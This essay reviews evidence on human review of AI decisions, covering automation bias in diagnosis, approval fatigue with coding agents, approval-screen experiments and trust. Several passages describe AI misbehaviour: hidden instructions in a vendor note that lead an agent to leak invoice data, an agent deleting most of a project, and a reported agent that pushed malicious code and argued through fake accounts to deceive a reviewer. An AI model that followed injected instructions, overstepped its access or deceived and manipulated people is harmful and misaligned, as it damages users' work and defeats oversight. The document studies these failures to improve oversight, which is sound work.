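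Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed such a trial in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

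The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The adjusted difference for the leading diagnosis was 18 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so if the harm was confined to the flawed cases, it was about twice as large there. Twenty hours of training clearly didn't fully protect the physicians from flawed advice, but we can't know whether it helped because the trial had no untrained group.

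It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone. Other experiments suggest that bad advice can have this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also says that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check.

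*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
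| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. In the formula, their catch rate would be roughly 45.5% and the beginners' roughly 19.8%. The most experienced group also misrated nearly a fifth of the images with correct suggestions. But the system was simulated, and the researchers had deliberately built up its credibility before the errors began, so these numbers don't transfer directly to a real clinic.

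Results from routine care differ. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared assessments before real medical consultations. When the researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes who had received an assessment, they did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about whether physicians reviewed the assessments, because ignoring them would have produced the same result.

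### When people add accuracy

Those physicians could question the patient themselves, which most trials don't allow. In a written case, the doctor and the model read the same few paragraphs, so the doctor can contribute only better reasoning. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static text cases or structured tasks. The trials may therefore underestimate reviewers who know something that the system doesn't. The shop's clerk might remember that a courier damaged a whole batch of lamps last week, or she might phone the customer. If her screen shows only what the agent saw, she is in the same position as the doctors in the written-case trials.

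A reviewer with no extra information can still help if she and the system make errors on different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this overlap in errors before they adopt a model. Clinicians and the model would diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital would count how often only one of them was wrong and how often both were. Two models might each be 90% accurate, but one could make the same mistakes as clinicians while the other was right on the cases they got wrong.

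In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's overall error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so they are wrong together about twice as often as they would be by chance.

With these numbers, the error rate also depends on who settles disagreements. If the clinician's answer always stands, the error rate rises from the model's 7.5% to 9.5%. If a third person settles every disagreement correctly, it falls to about 1.5%, even though the clinician is less accurate than the model. No real person would be right every time, but Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, which is in effect the second-reader pattern.

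Some evidence suggests that people and models make different errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than one model's errors differed from another's. But they also cite mammography research that found that lesions difficult for radiologists were difficult for AI too. To their knowledge, nobody has published the full breakdown they propose for a hospital's own cases, so a hospital that assumes people and models err independently is mostly guessing.

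Independence is also easy to lose once one party sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues recommend making the reviewer commit to a judgement first, but the evidence that this improves the final decision is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, overall scores did not differ significantly between doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the model's opinion first. However, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would guide treatment.

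Part of the reason may be that the model also anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. Software can prevent this by getting the model's answer before passing on the doctor's, since an instruction to ignore text already in the conversation evidently isn't enough.

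But judging first has a drawback even when the software keeps the answers apart. A person who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad. In the kidney trial, the doctors who stayed wrong in those 93 cases had all answered first. In the formula, judging first would tend to raise both *c* and *f*. It therefore suits a reviewer who is at least as good as the system, or a process in which somebody else settles disagreements, but it is a worse choice when a weaker reviewer makes the final decision.

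### Explanations and confidence displays

To help reviewers tell good outputs from bad ones, a system can show them its reasoning or how confident it is, but neither made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation. That gain was measured against people working alone, however, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the result doesn't establish cause.

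An explanation's format may matter as much as its presence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

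Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group and 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis. The list of five produced no significant gain. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists given the list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those given step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else.

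Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning, in 25% to 31% of cases. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned in steps and 75% when it didn't. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was not significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, although, as they point out, this comparison excludes the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

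Radiologists also had to find the right diagnosis after spotting a wrong one. Those in the step-by-step group rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses and accepted more than 90% of its correct ones. If every rejection of a wrong diagnosis had led to the right one, the group would have scored at least 86%. But every group scored below the model's own 80%, so no more than about half of those rejections can have ended in a correct diagnosis. By contrast, a clerk who sees that a refund is ten times too large usually knows what it should be.

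*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most promising result for a confidence display, from a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians learned how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmarks and saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light next to each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

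The rating was the average verdict of three language models from different families, so at least two came from outside ChatGPT's family. The display may have worked when many earlier ones didn't because these outside verdicts gave the physicians new information about the case. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. Other models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors that ChatGPT makes naturally and that they share. The shop could similarly have a second model read each receipt and mark the requests where the two models disagree on the date. That would direct the clerk's attention to the misread receipt, unless the second model misread it in the same way.

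## Why reviewers approve actions they should stop

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests. If a second model points a clerk to a misread receipt, whether she looks at it depends partly on how many requests she has already answered that day. Unlike automation bias, approval fatigue doesn't require her to trust the system. She may have stopped forming an opinion about each request before she clicks "approve".

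### How a working session wears attention down

On the day of the lamp refund, 498 of the agent's 500 decisions are right. A clerk who approved everything without looking would be right 99.6% of the time, and she would see no sign on her screen of the two mistakes. Reading every request properly would fill her eight-hour day and, even if she missed nothing, she would find one mistake every four hours on average. Almost every quick approval turns out fine, so she gets used to approving quickly.

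A programmer who uses a coding agent wants a working program, and reviewing the agent's actions interrupts that work. Each request for approval holds the agent up until the programmer answers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and surveyed another 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. Another read each request before answering and found it exhausting.

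Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this figure is probably an underestimate because the answers were self-reported.

In the same survey, however, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort if dangerous requests look dangerous. A reviewer who works this way might catch the shop's $940 refund but would probably miss the mistaken refusal.

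*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It compares two guards for the same coding agent. One requests approval for five actions, and the reviewer reads each request carefully. The other requests approval for every action, so by the time a malicious one comes up, she has approved hundreds of harmless ones and approves it too. The second guard involves more oversight but has a worse result. The example is hypothetical, and it leaves out the risk that the first guard never requests approval for the malicious action.

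### The planted command

The largest test of how well people review such requests comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

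Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that can approve or block actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

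| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a poor backstop for the check, because they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of these failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. If everyone had done as well as the early group, about 180 testers would have stopped it instead of 143. Testers may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a codebase that wasn't theirs.

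That last possibility makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to real work. A tester could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the figure could be biased in either direction.

Each tester faced only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers and doesn't show how one person changes as they tire. Because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, the late group may include more people who never read them closely.

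Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want manual approval to look bad, since it published the study when it announced that the automated check would become the default on several of its plans. It reports catch rates for the study but not how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. He still wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

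The study is good evidence that many people will approve a dangerous command when it arrives in an ordinary-looking prompt, but weaker evidence about how many would do so with their own work at risk.

Taken at face value, its figures also give a rough answer to the puzzle of the two guards. Suppose a reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous commands they are shown when there are few prompts, and 5% when there are many. A guard that asks rarely will then stop more dangerous commands than one that asks about everything, provided it asks about at least 30% of them.

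Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and the manual sessions may have contained riskier work, because Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

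### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it grants that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

We can't tell from an approval rate whether a reviewer is paying attention. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous, one reviewer might reject all five, along with 25 harmless actions that she would rather the agent didn't take. Another might pay no attention, reject 30 harmless actions by chance, and approve all five dangerous ones. Both would have approved 97%. We could tell them apart by planting a dangerous command among the requests and checking who rejects it. Even a perfect clerk at the shop would approve 99.6% of the agent's decisions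 on the day of the lamp refund, which is higher than the Claude Code users' rate.

Claude Code users reject plans more often than single actions, so the 3% rejection rate for single actions evidently doesn't come from a general reluctance to refuse. But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach. A plan is also easier to read than a shell command, and it usually arrives before the work has started, when there is less to interrupt. The contrast fits approval fatigue, but it would also appear if users were fully attentive and plans were wrong more often than commands.

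Users' choice of settings is more telling. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or turned off prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Some of these users may be working in isolated environments where little can go wrong, but prompts that so many people turn off are at least a nuisance to them. The 97% figure also excludes the prompts they have turned off.

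Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. Suppose a clerk approved 200 refunds in a row for damaged lamps, and the shop's software then began approving them without asking her. If she had stopped reading the requests after the first 50, the software would be relying on 150 approvals that she gave without checking.

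### When the request hides the effect

Even an alert reviewer can approve a harmful action if the request doesn't show what will happen. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. An agent first labelled most of the reports, and the researchers then reviewed its work.

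They found that user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the actions went ahead automatically, for instance because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs without asking. In 31, the user faced an approval request that didn't reveal the action's effect. (At least six reports fall into both groups.)

In most of the 105 cases, nobody was asked about the harmful action, so nobody approved it carelessly. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to users choosing to avoid prompts, which can number in the hundreds per session. That choice can stay in effect after the reason for it has passed. One person turned off a coding tool's deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

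The 31 uninformative requests are a different problem. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In a similar example from Willison, a software package tells the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them is malicious. In both examples, a fresh reviewer would see the same harmless-looking request as a tired one, and either would have to open the script or look up the program to find out more.

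We can't learn from these reports how often review works, because someone who stops an agent from deleting a folder has little to report. Review was also only one of several weak points. The model's mistakes contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, and flaws in the software that runs the agent's commands contributed in 218.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better approval screen helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

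The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 using each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests wrongly denied | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
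| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last screen showed reviewers that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. They had to decide for themselves whether this broke the instruction.

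Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Rearranging them made no difference for violations that depended on a connection across several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

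Each improvement in the catch rate also came with more wrongful denials. With the short description, reviewers stopped 45% of unsafe requests and denied 8.3% of safe ones. By the break-even formula from earlier, *f* / (*c* + *f*), review would then lower the total number of errors only if more than 15.6% of requests were unsafe. With the best screen, the threshold is almost the same, at 15.7%. On a day with two unsafe requests among 500, reviewers with these rates would stop an average of 1.5 unsafe requests and wrongly deny about 71 safe ones using the best screen, compared with 0.9 and about 42 using the short description.

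Those denial rates would probably fall in practice. Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, so suspicion was reasonable, and Hossain and colleagues note that professionals who rarely meet a violation may behave differently. The better screen is worth having where one leaked file does more harm than dozens of delayed ones. But it roughly doubled the time per decision compared with the short description, and the extra reading gives busy people a reason to stop reading. Twelve decisions are too few to tell whether the benefit would last through fifty decisions.

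### When people do stop the agent

Reviewers did considerably better in some experiments than in Anthropic's. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Excluding the one most often approved, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, they blocked about two thirds.

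| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1, sometimes after 50 or more harmless prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

This pattern fits the earlier point that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. But it doesn't isolate the cause, because Yan's participants had other advantages. Each request described the action in plain language, and most people know without training whether they want an assistant to read their private messages.

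Yan's experiment also gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group asked about every action, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach (confidence interval 8 to 32). They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two thirds of the time, compared with 40% for the other group.

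Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The second group saw only the overreaching actions that their own rules sent to them, so the two approval rates aren't perfectly comparable. The session may also have been too short for fatigue to matter much, since people spent only a little over two minutes making decisions on 18 actions. Still, the result suggests that cutting the number of requests doesn't guarantee that reviewers will pay closer attention.

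Careful code review doesn't seem to guarantee careful approval of an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

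Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey data are self-reported and can't establish cause, but they give little support to the hope that warning developers about incidents will make them review requests more closely.

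Developers who habitually inspect diffs, which show what has changed in each file, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without looking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which would fit the results from the approval screens.

People also catch serious cases outside experiments. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), an agent under test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student from outside the project had spotted the problem and warned the maintainer. The agent argued back through two fake accounts until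 the student began to doubt his conclusion, so he ran the code in isolation, which settled the question. Unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, he had chosen to examine this one change, and he could see what the code did.

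## What human review does for trust

A clerk who approves refund requests without reading them may still reassure customers. Whether this reassurance counts in favour of human review depends on which kind of trust we mean.

### Reliance, warranted trust and acceptance

*Reliance* is a user's willingness to depend on a system. The shop's manager relies on the refund agent if she lets it issue refunds. *Warranted trust* is trust that the system's reliability justifies, so whether trust in the agent is warranted depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. *Public acceptance* is the willingness of the people affected, here the customers, to regard the agent's decisions as fair or legitimate.

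An AI system's reliability, people's reliance on it and their acceptance of it don't always match. A manager in a hurry may rely on an agent that nobody has tested, and customers may object to an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. A customer may also use a system she thinks is unfair because she wants a refund and has nobody else to ask.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, calls trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little reject help they should have taken. A clerk who approves the $940 refund without checking it because the agent is usually right trusts the agent too much. The doctors in the kidney trial who kept their own wrong diagnoses trusted GPT-5 too little. Making people trust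 a system more is therefore an improvement only if they trusted it too little. Trust can also be more or less specific. The manager might, for example, have good reason to trust the agent with order records but not with photographed receipts.

### How review could earn trust

The usual case for review as a source of trust runs roughly like this:

1. Human review reduces the harm that the system does.
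2. People know that the review takes place.
3. So the extra trust they place in the system is warranted.

The shop can satisfy the second premise by adding a sentence to its emails. If the first premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows, but customers will still trust the system more because they cannot see the difference. Green (2022) warns of this kind of false security in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

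In an experiment, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

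People who couldn't make adjustments chose the model 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points, and average confidence in the predictions rose from 41 to 48 out of 100. But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to change them by less when they did.

Most of these participants probably knew little about American high schools, and they got no feedback, so a clerk who knows the refund policy might do much better. Still, reliance and confidence rose in the experiment while accuracy fell. Wrong advice can also sway a reviewer, as the medical trials showed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in people judging defendants in simulated cases.

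Review can reduce harm without warranting trust. In Michigan, it may well have reduced false fraud accusations, but anyone who believed an accusation because a person had reviewed it would still have been wrong nearly half the time. Trust is warranted only if the harm that remains after review is low enough and people have some evidence that it is, which the mere presence of a reviewer doesn't provide.

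### Whether people prefer decisions that involve a person

People often prefer human assessments to algorithmic ones. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, compared reactions to identical assessments and found that people thought less of the ones from an algorithm. But a study that doesn't vary how well the system performs can't show whether people value human involvement for its own sake or because they expect a person to catch errors.

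Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to separate the two. They showed each of 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and four other features. Wang and colleagues could therefore estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

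| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can ask for human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
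| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants valued having a person in the decision about as much as removing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. The person's advantage did not rise with the error rate. It was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. This suggests that applicants wanted the person for more than catching mistakes, since otherwise they should have valued her more when there were more mistakes to catch. (The drop at 30% depends on the statistical model, so it is weak evidence that people value her less when errors are common.) The value of re-review didn't rise with the error rate either.

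Two of the arrangements include a human. In one, the AI screens applicants first and nobody reads the applications it rejects, so no person can correct a wrongful rejection. Job seekers preferred the other, in which a person could see every application, but only by 3 points, and this preference didn't grow with the error rate. Having a person somewhere in the process seems to have mattered much more to them than whether that person could correct a wrongful rejection, the mistake they had most reason to fear.

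Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value a procedure as a sign of respect, regardless of what it corrects. Applicants may instead doubt that re-review works in a system that makes many errors, or take the offer of re-review as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than stated. The choices were hypothetical, participants couldn't reject both systems, and human review added no delay or cost.

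*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested how explanations, human oversight and the right to contest a loan decision affected how fair people found it. According to Wang and colleagues, a supervising human made no difference, though people did value explanations and the chance to contest the decision. Wang and colleagues think their own result may differ because their human made the decision instead of supervising it, and because their participants had to choose between two systems. The second difference matters for the shop because a customer who receives one email has no rival system to compare, so a line saying that a person checked her refund may affect her less than the table suggests.

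The job seekers also gave some evidence that people may use a system without accepting it. On a five-point scale, they rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy and intended to apply anyway. A company therefore can't conclude from the number of people using its system that they accept how it makes decisions.

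### From approving to monitoring

People who use coding agents can often choose how closely to check them, so their habits give some evidence about reliance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how these habits change with experience of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

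People who trust an agent more also interrupt it more, which Anthropic explains as a change in how they oversee it. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she rarely has to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. She has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". If she watches closely, she may oversee the agent as well as before with far fewer clicks.

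But interruptions would probably rise even if she were paying less attention, because she can no longer correct the agent by refusing a request. To compare her oversight before and after, we'd need to count refusals and interruptions together. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to go on alone in 7%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but about nine in ten turns still ran without interruption, and we can't tell how many of those anyone watched.

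The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. Anthropic published the data on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, that the product asks for manual approval by default, and that software is easier to test than most other work. A shift towards monitoring might be slower in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

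Salerno and colleagues found support for both readings. In their survey of software practitioners, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. (Respondents could choose both.) The survey also found that 31.8% step back after an agent has performed reliably several times, so their trust is at least based on a record.

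Other reasons for stepping back had less to do with reliability. One interviewee stopped caring about requests because they all looked similar. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said he wouldn't read anything and would ship the code if it passed a test. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than from growing trust. It may also reflect trust in the environment rather than the agent, since 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated one. The study of planted commands suggests that many approvals come from people who haven't read the request.

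We need to know how the work turned out to tell whether growing reliance is warranted. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with calibrated trust, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Review as a trial period

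A company that bases trust on performance could review everything at first and stop once the system has performed well enough. Several of the 18 senior practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) described this plan. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles said that humans should always be in the loop at the start, and that companies can remove them gradually as they gain confidence in the system. Review before action was still the default in these organisations, and monitoring was the exception. Some had to keep humans involved however well the system performed. One bank requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems, and another interviewee works on defence systems for which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

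The consultant also described a trial that ended too soon. Engineers gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later test, it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown. Any confidence based on the earlier tests applied only to the vehicle as it was before the change.

These interviews show how practitioners think trust should grow, but not whether systems released in this way do better. To use evidence to decide when to end its own trial, the shop would need to estimate the agent's error rate from more than a day of data. Two mistakes in one day's 500 decisions is 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. If the agent kept making two mistakes a day for 20 days, the shop would have 40 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and the interval would narrow to about 0.3% to 0.5%. The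 manager could then use the earlier comparison of losses to decide whether review still prevents more harm than it causes.

Some errors, such as paying a stranger, are so serious that the shop hopes never to see one. As a rule of thumb, if an error hasn't occurred in *n* independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 decisions without such an error, or six days' work, we could be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

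This assumes that somebody would have noticed the error. If the clerk catches 60% of such errors and finds none in 3,000 decisions, the limit rises to one in 600, and if she catches only 10%, it rises to one in 100. A clerk who has stopped reading will also report no errors, so the shop has to measure her catch rate separately, with blind rechecks or planted errors, before her approvals can end the trial. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a customer who receives $940 instead of $94 may never mention it.

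The record is also evidence only about the kinds of cases it contains. If five requests a day involve more than $500, the shop would need 600 days to collect 3,000 of them. A clean record made up mostly of small refunds might justify ending review for small refunds, but not yet for large ones. If the shop changes the model or the refund policy, or fraudsters start forging a new type of receipt, the old error rate may no longer hold. An architect in defence surveillance told Bosch and colleagues that his organisation was working on ways to detect gradual changes in a system's behaviour. The shop could keep auditing a random sample after the trial and decide in advance at what error rate it would bring the clerk back.

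A low error rate may still not satisfy customers, since the job seekers wanted a person involved even when the system made relatively few mistakes. In that experiment, however, the right to re-review and the option of a human from the start together added 28.5 points, about as much as having a person make the decision. That total assumes that the two effects add up and hold when the AI decides alone, though re-review seemed to be worth slightly less in that case. A shop with good evidence for ending routine review might therefore keep much of its customers' goodwill by letting any of them ask for a person. But the job seekers were choosing between hypothetical employers, and customers waiting for $94 may want different things.

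## What the law requires of a reviewer, and who is responsible

Even if a company has good evidence for ending routine review, the law may still require it to keep a person involved. Some laws limit the decisions that a company can leave entirely to a machine. Others require companies to build systems that people can supervise and to appoint people to supervise them. Still others let the person affected by a decision ask for a human to reconsider it.

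Only a limit on fully automated decisions tends to put a person in the loop. A company can often meet a duty to make oversight possible with a supervisor on the loop. A right to reconsideration involves a person only after a customer complains, when the decision has usually taken effect. A company can therefore comply with one of these rules and still break another.

### Decisions made solely by machine

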